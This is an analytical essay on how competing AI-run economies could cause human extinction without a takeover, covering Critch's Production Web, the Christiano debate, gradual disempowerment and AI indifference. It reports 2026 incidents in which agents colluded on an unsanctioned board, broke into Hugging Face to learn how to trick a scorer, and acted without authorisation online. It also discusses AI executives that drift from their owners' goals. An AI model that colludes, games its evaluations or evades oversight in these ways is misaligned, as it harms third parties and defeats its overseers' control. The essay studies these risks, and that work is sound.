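# What must be true for competing AI economies to cause human extinction as a side effect

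## The extinction story without a takeover, and the conditions it relies on

Most accounts of how artificial intelligence (AI) could end humanity involve a takeover, in which one AI system or coordinated group seizes decisive power and humans die in the struggle or later. A smaller body of writing describes another route, in which nobody seizes power. Companies and states hand more and more of their work to AI systems, the systems trade mainly with one another, and their economy keeps growing until it has used up or spoiled what humans need to live. The outcome is side-effect extinction, meaning the death of all humans as a by-product of activity that does not aim at it.

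The story is set in a multipolar world, where several AI systems, firms or states hold power and none can dictate to the rest. The literature consists largely of short fictional scenarios with arguments attached. These scenarios can help readers understand, step by step, how extinction could happen, but they don't establish how likely it is.

### The Production Web

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, uses the term "production web" for a network of automated companies that supply one another and need no human input. He told four versions of the story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021).

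Version 1a begins when researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Competing technology companies turn it into "management assistant" software, which studies a firm's cash flows, workflows and communications and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers soon find that the software can manage their staff directly and even settle quarrels between employees. It spreads through nearly every industry and replaces managers at several levels, sometimes including chief executives. Firms that don't adopt it fall behind their competitors, so every firm is under pressure to use it.

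Then the automated firms start to favor doing business with each other, because they close deals faster than firms that still wait for a human to sign. A small economy forms among mostly automated businesses in materials, real estate, construction and utilities. A new kind of manufacturer joins them, with robots that can build almost anything given raw materials, a site, a few 3D printers and electricity. The group can now keep going without outside input. One member develops software that does engineering work, including upgrades to the management software, and within a few years most of these companies have retired all their human workers on very generous packages.

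Each company's objective is roughly to maximise production in its sector. Its real objective is encoded in a large, opaque network of parameters that developers tuned for good business practice during the early software boom.

For a long time, goods and services are plentiful and cheap, so people have little to complain about. The companies find human-run banks too slow and switch to purely digital currencies, which leaves regulators without the paper trail they need for audits. The courts can't intervene on antitrust grounds either, because antitrust policy is guided by consumer welfare and consumers are doing well. Even the companies' own board members can no longer tell whether the companies serve humanity or merely appease it.

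Eventually everyone agrees that the companies' objectives conflict with human survival. By then nobody can shut the facilities down, because they are everywhere and well defended, and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies no longer have to keep humans content, and less and less of what they do benefits humans. They deplete arable land, drinking water and atmospheric oxygen, which hardly matter to machines, until humans cannot survive.

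In version 1b, software replaces engineers before it replaces managers. In version 1c, banks automate and governments demand proper reports, but countries with laxer rules boom while stricter ones relax their rules or decline. Version 1d takes place in little more than a year. Self-running trading organisations win people over with free houses and food, then cover the Earth with factories that build factories.

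Critch and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell retold the story with a more open ending in *TASRA* (2023), a classification of large-scale risks from AI. At best, people manage a shutdown that causes decades of economic dislocation and perhaps famine. Otherwise, they end up in armed conflict with the companies or perish before they have organised a defence. To make the dependence plausible, Critch and Russell compare it to that of some ant species that feed on acacia trees, eventually lose the ability to digest anything else, and spend their lives guarding the tree. They also cite the oil industry, which humans built and now find very hard to regulate, let alone close.

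### A process that does not depend on who carries it out

Critch told four versions of the story, with different agents and a different order of events, to make a point about causes. In every version, automation increases, human control decreases, and everyone eventually dies. He calls what the versions share a "robust agent-agnostic process", meaning one that continues no matter which agents carry out its steps.

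His everyday example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if something distracts one of them, the others keep walking and the straggler hurries to rejoin them. It is agent-agnostic because the people in front pick the route for the rest, but who is in front changes along the way. Someone who wants to keep one person away from the restaurant may find it easier to talk the whole group out of going than to detach that person.

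In the Production Web, the process is competitive pressure to produce. Critch describes this pressure as a control loop, meaning that it corrects departures from its course, as a thermostat does. Because humans are slow producers, a firm that keeps its human managers loses business to firms that have let theirs go, and the automated share of production keeps rising. This happens whether managers or engineers are replaced first.

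How people describe the risk affects the remedy they favor. Those who focus on the agents will want every AI system and company to have a strong preference against human extinction, while those who focus on the process will want to reduce competitive pressure to a tolerable level. Critch concedes that nobody has yet worked out what that level would be. He thinks both remedies are valuable and arguably necessary, but he denies that aligning or shutting down particular systems would be enough, since others would take over their part. One commenter under the post ranked it among the most important pieces ever written on AI doom. Another, whose view was close to the one the alignment researcher Paul Christiano expressed in the same comments, thought it distracted from bigger problems that do concern agents.

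### How an economy could stop serving people

The hardest step to picture may be how companies that began by selling to people end up selling only to each other. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander worked through this step in *Ascended Economy?* (2016), five years before Critch's post. The title is his term for an economy that is no longer tied to human purposes.

He starts with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor hopes to improve the world, the workers have families to support, the chief executive wants a very big yacht, the shareholders are saving for retirement, and a mother buys a car to take her child to soccer practice. He then replaces the inventor with an optimising algorithm, the workers with robots, and the chief executive with software that runs the business. Each replacement is good for the company's profits. Finally, he supposes that an automated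 investment fund owns the company and that the batteries go into trucks that haul raw materials between other automated firms. The figures still show growth, but no human wants anything the company does.

Alexander imagined a simple case with two firms, one that buys steel and sells mining robots and one that buys mining robots and sells steel. They could keep each other in business forever. He doubted that anyone would create such an economy by design. The first companies exist to sell to people and the next ones to sell to those companies, so all demand should trace back to humans. He suggested, less certainly, that share ownership would too. But such an economy might arise by accident. A loop might form without anyone planning it, or each firm in a chain of a hundred might serve the next one's needs slightly wrong, until the last serves no purpose that a person would recognise. Alexander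 did not expect this to happen, because he thought a superintelligent system would suddenly emerge from a laboratory before such an economy had time to develop.

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) list this risk as "Type 2b", economic displacement of humans, in which most people have no power to bid for the preservation of their own species. They judge that mass unemployment is not enough to cause this, and that even an economy in which machines do most of the trading and consuming would be bleak to many people but not yet a threat to human survival. The threat arises when autonomous corporations also move into mining, oil drilling and forestry, and some combination of them can sustain and expand itself without people. Humans then have nothing to offer that the corporations need, and lose the leverage that trade gave them.

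At that point, the machine economy could become what Critch and Krueger call "prepotent". A prepotent technology transforms the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, including through farming and industry, and no group of humans alive at the time could stop it even if they all agreed to. The definition requires neither superintelligence nor a single system with a plan.

### Why people would die of it

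Losing control of an economy does not in itself kill anyone, so Critch and Krueger use what they call the human fragility argument to explain how extinction could follow. Humans need oxygen, liquid water, complex food, air and water free of poisons, and a fairly narrow range of temperature, pressure and radiation. Machines already operate outside these conditions, under the ocean, in space and on Mars. Most of the states in which a powerful technology could leave the Earth would therefore be fatal to humans. Any one way of ruining the habitat is unlikely, but there are many, and one is enough. If nobody tries to make a prepotent technology safe, it will probably leave the Earth as uninhabitable for humans as a planet picked at random.

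The argument depends on the words "picked at random", as Critch and Krueger recognise. They treat the technology as a draw from a distribution that human effort can shift. More coordinated work on safety lowers the risk, by an amount they decline to estimate. In a machine economy, they say, lowering the risk would require the leading corporations to coordinate to provide, or at least allow, some equivalent of social assistance and environmental protection for humans, for reasons unrelated to what humans produce.

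A later scenario, "unintentional omnicide," comes from *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025), which uses "omnicide" for the killing of all or almost all humans. In this scenario, starvation is the main cause of death, and AI gains influence through elections as well as markets. Language models take over business correspondence by 2026. Humanoid robots become common from 2027. They are good at laundry and accounting and pleasant to talk to, and many people come to regard theirs as friends. By 2028 or 2029, people widely debate whether robots are sentient, and more and more jurisdictions grant some robots legal rights like those of humans. AI politicians also appear, at first as advisers to human candidates who all but promise to follow their advice without question, and later, in some countries, as elected officials.

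In the story, fleets of unionised robots enter the workforce in 2030 as legal persons. They soon do nearly all economically valuable work, and humans become a minority of both consumers and voters. In region after region, land earns more when covered with solar panels and other infrastructure for machines than when farmed. Food supplies shrink, and in some places pollution that machines do not notice reaches levels toxic to humans. People protest, but they lack the money or votes to back their demands. Some turn to violence, and the machines kill them as pests. Within a few years after farming is abandoned worldwide, most of the remaining humans have starved or died of other side effects.

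The killing of the protesters makes "unintentional" an awkward label for this extinction. Critch and Tsimerman count an omnicide as intentional if it grows out of an intent to kill even some people, and the machines kill the protesters on purpose. The label still applies because those killings are not what finally wipes out humanity. But they remove people who were trying to change course, so it is fair to ask whether famine alone would have caused the extinction. The dates in the story are fictional.

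### Takeover, war and disempowerment

Side-effect extinction differs from takeover in how humans lose power. In a takeover, a system or coalition seizes it. In versions 1a to 1c of the Production Web, humans gradually lose control through thousands of decisions by firms that automate and trade for ordinary commercial reasons. Version 1d is closer to a takeover. Armed drones visit some national leaders to encourage them to give up their nuclear weapons, and three of the trading organisations agree to divide the planet among themselves, which looks much like a coordinated group seizing decisive power.

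War is another separate case, although it can have the same structure. Critch's post includes a "Flash War", in which two countries set up automated systems to detect an attack and answer it with annihilation. One system malfunctions and everyone dies. Nobody wanted that, and the underlying process of deterring threats with threats would run much the same with or without human officers in the loop. War differs from side-effect extinction because weapons are built to kill, while in side-effect extinction people die from things built for other purposes, such as solar farms or mining operations.

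The extinction story is most often confused with disempowerment. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states have served human interests largely because they needed human labour and cooperation, and that they will drift away from those interests once AI replaces both. Under relative disempowerment, humans keep their wealth, and may even grow richer through shares or a basic income, but have less and less part in economic decisions. Under absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs in a nominally rich economy, because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, or because the supply chains that feed them are neglected. Kulveit and colleagues regard permanent disempowerment as an existential catastrophe whether or not anyone dies, and think it could plausibly lead to extinction. *Gradual Disempowerment*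 is therefore evidence for the early part of the extinction story, but only absolute disempowerment bears on the final part.

Much of the recent discussion stops short of extinction. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and multi-agent, and traces it to the point where people have lost their jobs and cannot afford what they need to survive. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios show societies sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, when a sociologist would expect conflict and resistance.

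Humans can also go extinct while remaining in control throughout. Critch and Krueger set aside the case in which humanity could save itself at every point but never does, and Critch and Tsimerman leave out falling birth rates. In the story told here, people want to live and can see what is killing them, but they have lost effective control, meaning the ability to change what the economy actually does. They can lose it and still hold legal title or office, as the board members in the Production Web do.

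### Alignment, cruxes and the list of conditions

An AI system is intent-aligned if it tries to do what its own user or owner wants. This is narrower than alignment with humanity as a whole, and the difference matters in a world where AI systems have many owners. A system can faithfully run a mining company for a client who cares about output and do nothing to protect a nearby river. Kulveit and colleagues hold that civilisation could drift away from human interests even while each AI system follows the goals it was given. Critch and Krueger use "misaligned" for any prepotent technology that humans could not survive, so by their definition a machine economy that kills everyone is misaligned even if each system in it does what its owner wants.

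A crux of a disagreement is a claim that would change your conclusion if you changed your mind about it. Suppose one person thinks that owners of intent-aligned systems would see the danger and stop in time, and another thinks that any owner who tried would go out of business. They can agree on every technical fact about the systems and still reach opposite conclusions about extinction, because their crux is how strong competition is.

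Competition is also the assumption that writers most easily leave unstated. Critch and Russell's analysis of the Production Web has four points: AI spread while it was helpful to its users; competitive pressure then drove institutions to hand over control; humans could not agree when to slow down or stop; and once the loop had closed, the companies had no incentive from production or consumption to protect human well-being. The analysis uses competition to explain why firms automate, but the last point also depends on it. A company with no commercial reason to keep humans alive might still do so at some modest cost, unless rivals that avoided the cost would drive it out of business. A commenter on Critch's post noticed that almost all the scenarios make a similar assumption, that a large part of the economy always can and does make the most efficient change, although in practice big firms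 can stay inefficient for a long time and customers can revolt.

With that assumption written out, the story relies on six conditions.

1. **Loss of effective control:** humans can no longer change what the economy does, whatever they own and whatever offices they hold.
2. **Indifference:** the AI systems that run the economy give human survival no weight, or too little to pay any cost for it.
3. **Competition:** firms and states that pay to keep humans alive lose out to rivals that do not.
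4. **No coordinating authority:** no state, treaty body or coalition is able to impose limits on all the major competitors.
5. **Growth on Earth:** the economy expands here rather than in space, and far enough to ruin the land, water, air or climate that humans need.
6. **Speed:** the expansion outruns human efforts to adapt to it or intervene.

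## Loss of effective human control

Effective human control is the capacity of humans to change an economy's course once enough of them decide that it must change, quickly enough and with little enough harm for them to survive. This control may extend to only part of an economy. For example, a company's board may be able to close its own mine but not anyone else's.

An economy that harms people can keep running for three reasons.

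- **Inability:** people want to change its course and cannot.
- **Unawareness:** people could change its course but don't see the need, perhaps because goods are cheap and the damage is slow.
- **Acceptance:** people could change its course, know where it is heading, and let it run.

People may fail to stop AI companies because they see no problem, because they choose not to act, or because they can't. Only the last is a loss of effective control, but all three occur in the Production Web scenario. During the boom, customers and courts see nothing wrong, and the boards have doubts but carry on. Later, everyone agrees that the companies have to stop, but nobody can stop them.

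Unawareness can't cause extinction by itself. Famine and foul water are hard to miss, and people who still had the power to act would probably use it well before the last of them died. Unawareness matters if the chance to act passes before the damage shows. If nearly everyone accepted extinction, it would happen without any loss of control, a case that Critch and Krueger set aside. If only a few very powerful people accepted it, everyone else might be unable to stop them.

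For this scenario to happen, people must eventually lose the ability to intervene, and something must keep them from intervening while they still can. Critch's explanation is competition. Whether competition is enough depends on whom the AI systems work for while people can still intervene, which Critch and Christiano debated at length in the comments under Critch's post.

### Where an aligned firm's resources go

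Critch expects companies to work hard at making AI systems do what their owners want, because it is profitable, so he thinks an additional researcher would do more good working on cooperation. Christiano objected in a six-step argument, asking how shareholders end up with nothing if companies do this.

1. Suppose that each firm's AI systems are intent-aligned with its shareholders.
2. Such a firm will automate as fully as any other. It will trade with automated suppliers, close deals fast and produce about as efficiently as possible. Full automation therefore doesn't reveal whether a firm still serves anyone.
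3. Competition makes firms produce and reinvest a great deal, but it doesn't settle what happens to the proceeds.
4. The proceeds belong to the shareholders, and every system in the firm is trying to benefit them. The firm can build up resources exactly as its rivals do and still spend them as its shareholders ask.
5. If food or oxygen runs short, systems that can build factories and supply electricity should put the same effort into securing what their owners need to live.
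6. An aligned chief executive that saw trouble coming would sit down with the board and say so. Even if most other firms had gone wrong, it would want human help in avoiding an outcome that is a catastrophe by its own lights too.

If all six hold, the shareholders don't starve, so at least one must fail in the story. Christiano thought the first fails, though Critch didn't acknowledge it. Critch had written that the firms' true objectives are opaque networks tuned for productive business practice, which sounded to Christiano like a direct statement that the firms are misaligned. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, read the story the same way.

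Christiano also compared the machine economy with the present one, in which humans trade under competition, those who produce more gain influence, and most of what they make still ends up as something that somebody wants. He saw no reason why replacing the humans with aligned machines would change this. Critch was less sure that this describes the present economy. He thinks humanity is on a slippery slope, and that many people already feel used by employers and institutions that have nothing to do with their values. Christiano replied that this is a familiar complaint about an economy that serves managers and investors better than line workers, and that it doesn't explain firms that fail their own shareholders.

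Another commenter doubted that firms have the goal in step 4 even now. Firms aim for a high share price, which is not the same as benefiting shareholders. Shareholders also need clean air, which the share price may not reflect.

The objection applies to fewer people than it seems to, because an aligned firm does not try to benefit someone who owns no shares and has nothing to sell. This hardly matters for extinction, since the owners would have to die too. But an economy could satisfy all of Christiano's steps and still let a large part of humanity go hungry.

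### Boards that give up their check-ins

Critch answered with a story about one company. At first its automated chief executive meets the board regularly, and the board's corrections keep it closer to what the board wants. Then the board sees that these meetings slow the company down, and tells the chief executive to act without them. The chief executive may give the warning in Christiano's sixth step, that its decisions will now fit the board's wishes less well, but the board tells it to go ahead anyway.

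Every board in this story wants the others to stop, but the boards fail to reach an agreement to stop together. Critch cites antitrust law, which limits what competitors may agree on, as part of the reason. He said he should have written "bargaining failure" more often in the original post, because he meant the stories to be about people taking part in a system they all think is bad.

Critch's second reply was that alignment is a matter of degree, whereas Christiano treats a system as either aligned or not. Critch would score alignment with a number, and he thought it unsafe to round a score close to 1 up to 1. His example was that 1 multiplied by itself a million times is still 1, while 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. This describes a company only if small errors compound and nobody corrects them. Critch acknowledged that a system that starts close enough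 to perfect alignment could instead move the rest of the way by itself, but he doubted that many systems would start close enough.

He also thought that firms will consider a system ready when it is reliable enough to maintain their competitive position. In his view, no single firm has a reason to ask whether the system is reliable enough for a world economy in which humans survive, so firms won't ask.

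Critch then described a version with countries instead of companies, in which two countries both want to preserve human values. A faction in one of them comes to prefer efficiency to those values, but the shift is too gradual to prompt the two countries' leaders to negotiate. The faction makes its country more productive, and the other country lets a similar faction grow to keep up. The AI systems in this version obey their users, but the users' priorities have changed.

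Christiano asked why the faction would win. People who care about human flourishing can also invest for future influence, and he thinks looking after humans would slow growth very little. Critch suggested that the production-minded parts of rival societies would cooperate with each other better than the societies themselves do. Christiano asked for an example and offered the widget industries of the United States and China. An American firm that gave its know-how to Chinese competitors would do worse than one that sold it, so competition should eliminate firms that give it away. Critch answered that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both gained. That gives firms a reason to make deals, but it doesn't explain why firms that value production for its own sake would beat firms that want profit for their owners.

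### Contented owners and drifting systems

In Christiano's view, Critch's chief executive is a textbook example of misalignment, not a slight or borderline case, because it keeps you happy with each decision while moving further and further from what you really want. He said the same of an agent that takes your belongings and returns them only if you check every day, and of one that behaves well only when you can see it and understands that its actions will kill you. He considered preventing such behavior the purpose of alignment research. He added that you would get such a chief executive if you gave the job to today's machine learning systems without making any progress on alignment.

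Another participant suggested that Critch and Christiano had different kinds of check-in in mind. If a small team can do a check-in in a couple of days, the system needs little correction, and Critch is right that it starts out only slightly off. If a check-in takes a large part of the effort that went into training the system, the system has drifted a long way, and Christiano's description fits better. The participant guessed that Christiano expects check-ins to get much harder as systems become more capable, while Critch expects them to stay fairly easy but still become too slow to compete.

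Christiano's argument about the chief executive is stronger than Critch's. Owners who cancel their check-ins still want to live, and an intent-aligned system would act on that. Cancelling the check-ins explains how a board loses oversight, but not why the system would stop working for the board. To explain that, Critch must also claim that the system's aims were wrong from the start or changed unnoticed, which is a claim about how AI systems turn out in training.

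Critch has shown that boards can give up oversight knowingly, after a warning, and for reasons that make sense to each of them. This would do little harm if the systems were well aligned, but it could do a great deal if they were only fairly well aligned, because the boards would have discovered problems through the check-ins they gave up. Christiano assumed that firms will have well-aligned systems in order to test the story, but he never claimed that they will.

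His sixth step also relies on the chief executive's foresight. One commenter imagined leaders trusting loyal AI systems with military decisions because the systems did well at everything else, even though they were bad at judging the risk of catastrophe. The researcher Carl Shulman, who also thinks well-advised great powers would step in to save themselves, found it implausible that leaders would delegate so completely to such incompetent systems. Any system powerful enough to be given that authority should be able to forecast the danger. The loss of farmland over several years would also leave more time than a war to discover that the forecasts were wrong.

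Rohin Shah, who summarised the post for a newsletter on alignment research, thought that poor alignment and poor coordination both make the story more plausible. He thought it would stop being plausible if people solved either problem or made it much less severe, and Critch agreed. On that reading, people die only if boards can't stop one another and the AI systems they no longer control also fail to look after people.

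### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that humans could lose control even if no chief executive goes astray. People deliberately steer economies, states and cultures by voting, striking, boycotting or choosing what to buy. But Kulveit and colleagues think that these institutions' need for human labour and cooperation does more than deliberate steering to keep them serving people. They think this need is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state without it.

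Labour is the simplest case. For more than a century, about 60 per cent of US output has gone to pay for human work, and consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent of output. Firms pay workers because they need their labour, and workers spend their wages on what firms produce. If AI systems do the work, households lose those wages and firms have less reason to make what households want. The decline may start before a job is automated, because once people expect automation, they and their employers have less reason to invest in training for the job, which makes automating it more attractive.

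Taxes similarly make governments depend on people. A state funded by taxes on its citizens' earnings has a reason to educate them and keep them productive. Kulveit and colleagues contrast this with rentier states, which get their revenue from oil or other rents. These states depend less on their citizens, which gives citizens less influence over them. A state funded by taxes on AI companies would be in much the same position.

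Governments also need consent, because even a totalitarian government needs people to staff its police and army, and those people can refuse an order or stand by while others overthrow it. A government with automated forces would not depend on their consent, and one with good enough surveillance could stop a protest before it began. Elections might continue, but politicians would rely on AI systems for advice on which laws to pass, how to draft them and what existing law means.

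The paper applies the same reasoning to culture. A belief that ruins the people who hold it tends to die out with them, which limits how much harm it can do. If AI systems can carry and spread beliefs without people, that limit no longer applies.

These institutions can correct one another, as when a state regulates a market, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that the same links can spread harm. The tobacco industry, for example, used its money to influence both governments and public attitudes for decades. Making up for people's weak position in the market can also weaken their position in politics. If a state taxes automated firms and pays everyone an income, people can eat, but they now depend on the state's payments while the state no longer depends on their taxes.

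This argument also suggests why people might not notice that they are losing influence. Output may be rising and public services improving at the same time, so the usual statistics would look good. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring influence directly, for instance through AI's share of national output or the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. They admit that many institutions have no outside reference point for judging how well they serve people.

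"Gradual Disempowerment" concludes that human extinction is a plausible result of disempowerment. In the past, institutions that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed, because they ran on human effort. An automated economy could keep running without meeting those needs. Keeping people alive and well takes substantial resources, and people who can no longer command resources may be unable to feed themselves. Since the disempowerment would be worldwide and permanent, there would be no unaffected country to help them.

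The argument is weakest here because removing the reason to keep people alive does not give anyone a reason to use up what they live on. Extinction also requires AI systems to outbid or displace people for land, water and energy until nobody is left, and the other conditions have to explain why they would. The comparison with rentier states supports only the earlier part of the argument, since governments in those states listen less to their people, but the populations do not die out. Kulveit and colleagues note that such states use their wealth to keep elites and soldiers loyal. An automated state would not need that loyalty, so the comparison can't settle whether its population would survive.

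Christiano's objection also applies to this argument. If everyone had an AI system that really worked for them, it would tell them what was happening and bargain on their behalf. Kulveit and colleagues accept part of this point, since they list such "AI delegates" among their remedies. But they don't think aligning individual systems is enough, and a delegate has little to bargain with if its client has no income and no effective vote.

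Humans could lose control even if they still own the machines. Beren Millidge, cited by Kulveit and colleagues, argued in 2025 that owning capital doesn't preserve power when technology changes fast. His example is the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position and lost power to entrepreneurs. But the aristocrats lost influence, not their lives, so the example fits relative disempowerment better than extinction.

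Jedlička (2026) raises what may be the most serious recent challenge, that societies would fight back long before extinction. Kulveit and colleagues can answer that strikes and revolts work because someone needs the people who take part. Resistance could therefore change the outcome if it comes while firms still need workers and governments still need soldiers, but the same resistance twenty years later might achieve nothing.

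### People who would accept replacement

In 2024 Critch argued that people might also fail to act in time because some of them wouldn't want to. He calls their attitude "successionism", meaning that they expect machines to replace humanity within the lifetime of people now living, and accept it. Critch expects 1 to 10 per cent of people to tolerate an economy that gradually stops serving humans. He expects this minority to gain power as this happens, until its members die as well.

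This partly answers Christiano's objection. The AI systems may be perfectly obedient, but their owners don't much mind if humanity ends. Some owners may not even put their own survival first. Better methods of making AI do what its owner wants would not help, and Critch is dismayed that people who work on AI risk pay so little attention to what obedient systems could do to the economy. He proposes strengthening the industries that serve humans rather than machines, such as healthcare, farming and education, so that they have the money and the motive to defend human interests. He has co-founded a healthcare company for this purpose.

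Critch has talked with hundreds of colleagues in AI, and thinks that more than 1 per cent of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10 per cent, are comfortable with causing human extinction in the service of other goals. These conversations were not a survey, and people may say such things about a distant future without being ready to act on them. Even if the figures are correct, a few per cent of the population can't decide the fate of the rest unless power becomes concentrated among them. Critch thinks it will, because those who tolerate a dehumanised economy will profit from it most. But if caring about humans costs a business very little, successionists have no great competitive advantage.

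People can also reach the same result without any belief about successor species. A commenter on Critch's 2021 post quoted the AI researcher Katja Grace, who imagined a man called Bob whose AI systems put every available resource into thriving companies. Bob prefers this to a long human future in which his own business is worse off. Grace suggests that Bob chose knowingly, but that the lawmakers and developers who left the decision to him may have done so by accident.

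When people like Bob accept replacement, everyone else is therefore left unable to prevent it. Their acceptance also makes this scenario harder to distinguish from a takeover. If the people who accept replacement act separately, each in their own business, the world is still multipolar and the deaths can still be a side effect. If they organise to bring it about, they are a coordinated group seizing decisive power, and if they also want humans gone, the deaths are no longer a side effect.

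### Agents and pauses in 2026

Events at the leading AI companies in 2026 give some evidence about control, although none involved an automated economy. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated how the agents behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately used an unsanctioned message board to help each other cheat, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their most common reason for attacking was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. The investigators found that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, but did not assess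 how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

The agents in the Production Web keep pursuing their goals in a similar way. OpenAI's agents were trying to score well on a test, and they damaged an outside company as a side effect. They also cooperated on a scale that nobody had planned. According to Greenblatt, OpenAI has said that agents had been using such boards in training since May. Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'* reports that OpenAI detected suspicious activity inside its own systems on 19 July, six days after the attack ended. So for a time, the company either didn't know what its agents were doing or didn't understand how serious it was.

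Stuart Russell called such events significant losses of control and warned that they could also happen in financial markets. The Hindustan Times article also reports the working definition of loss of control that a United Nations scientific panel on AI adopted in September: humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. This definition applies to one system at a time, so a country could reliably direct, constrain and stop every system it runs and still be unable to change what its economy does.

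Developers did pause some AI training after July. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes significant costs and delays to research. OpenAI also added monitoring, which uses an estimated 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it monitors. Its staff are expected to halt an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. Nolan's *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) reports that Anthropic, a rival developer, temporarily halted some of its own training after its agents took unauthorised action on the internet.

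Under strong competition, these companies added check-ins and accepted the delays, which is the opposite of what Critch's boards do. They may have had little choice so soon after a public scandal, and the pauses were short. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again in late September and said it expected to have to "hit pause" in future. Training resumed on 1 October, less than a week after the company announced the pause.

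Later news is also mixed. In October METR and Redwood reported that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups have not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Anthropic's pause in November went further than any earlier one. It delayed the main training of the company's next model by at least six weeks, although no incident had forced it to. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) adds that smaller research projects continue, and that Anthropic had just raised $81.3 billion on the stock market. A company with less money might not be able to afford such a delay, and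 six weeks is too short to show whether rivals will take advantage of it.

All these decisions concerned training runs. A company that stops one loses money and time, but nobody goes hungry as a result. In the extinction scenario, people can't shut the companies down, partly because they depend on those companies for basic needs. Nothing that happened in 2026 tested whether people would or could shut companies down under those conditions.

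This year's evidence on collective control is weaker than its evidence on individual companies. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing AI progress. They wrote that each company and each country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Critch's boards think much the same about one another. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, now wants the rules written into law because he sees no other way to make everyone comply.

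David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan regulatory capture, meaning rules that large companies can afford and small ones can't. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios column, reports that eleven weeks after Amodei's first appeal in September, the government had passed no new laws and there was no real enforcement. The companies have a voluntary accord with the White House. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the signatories agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by 31 January 2027.

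## Indifference of AI systems to human survival

For everyone to die, the AI systems must also be indifferent to whether humans live. People who have lost control of an economy can still survive if the systems that run it keep them alive, just as zoo animals have no say in how the zoo works but are fed by their keepers.

### What counts as indifference

Let *w* be the largest share of its resources that an AI system would give up simply so that humans survive, and let *c* be the share needed to keep them alive. Let *b* be any profit the system makes from having people around, for example by trading with them. It will keep people alive if *w* + *b* is greater than *c*.

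A system is completely indifferent if *w* is zero, but the extinction scenario only requires *w* to be too small to cover the gap between *c* and *b*. The same system might therefore keep people alive while doing so takes few resources and let them die once it takes too many.

A hostile system has a negative *w*, meaning it would give up resources to have people dead. If it killed everyone, their deaths would be its aim, not a side effect.

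Slight concern means a *w* that is tiny but positive. A reader of Ryan Greenblatt's essay *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (Redwood Research, 2025) gave an example. Suppose an AI loses 1 point for each living human it kills, gains 10 points if humans get a star to use as they like, and gains 1,000 if it uses the star itself. It would lose far more points by killing eight billion people than it could gain from the whole solar system, so it would let them live but never give them a star.

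An AI may also care about something that only resembles human welfare. The same reader imagined a system that fills its computers with crude simulated humans who praise its work. Such a system might do well on many tests of kindness and still take the land and water that real people need.

### Why an indifferent system would kill people

Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that advanced AI could kill everyone. In *But why would the AI kill us?* he considers what a truly indifferent AI would do with life on Earth. Plants, animals and people contain energy, which is useful for almost any goal. The sun contains far more, but the AI can use both, and it gains from burning the biosphere as long as this yields more energy than it takes. Earth would also freeze if the AI surrounded the sun with solar collectors.

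Soares adds that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, and that killing them might be easier for the first than monitoring them. A commenter replied that assigning several superintelligent guards to each person would take few resources compared with keeping that person alive. In any case, killing people to prevent a rival would be deliberate, so only Soares's point about resources is relevant to extinction as a side effect.

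Eliezer Yudkowsky, also of MIRI, wrote *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* to argue against people who think AI will leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the sun's light. Yudkowsky compares an AI sparing that light to the billionaire Bernard Arnault giving you $77, which is about the same fraction of his $170 billion. Arnault could easily afford to send you the money, but he won't unless he wants to.

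Yudkowsky argues that an AI that wanted people to live could keep them alive without a large solar system. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so all of humanity needs about 800 gigawatts, a small part of the sunlight that reaches Earth. In his view, human survival therefore depends almost entirely on what the AI wants and hardly at all on the size of the solar system.

Few participants in this debate deny that complete indifference would be deadly. Paul Christiano, who argued with Critch about aligned firms, thinks pollution from rapid industrialisation is a much more plausible cause of death than a shell of solar collectors, a view close to the Production Web scenario. Greenblatt also expects that everyone would die, probably as a by-product of industrial expansion, if AI systems held all the power and had no motive to keep people alive. But both doubt that AI systems would be completely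 indifferent.

### How little concern would be enough

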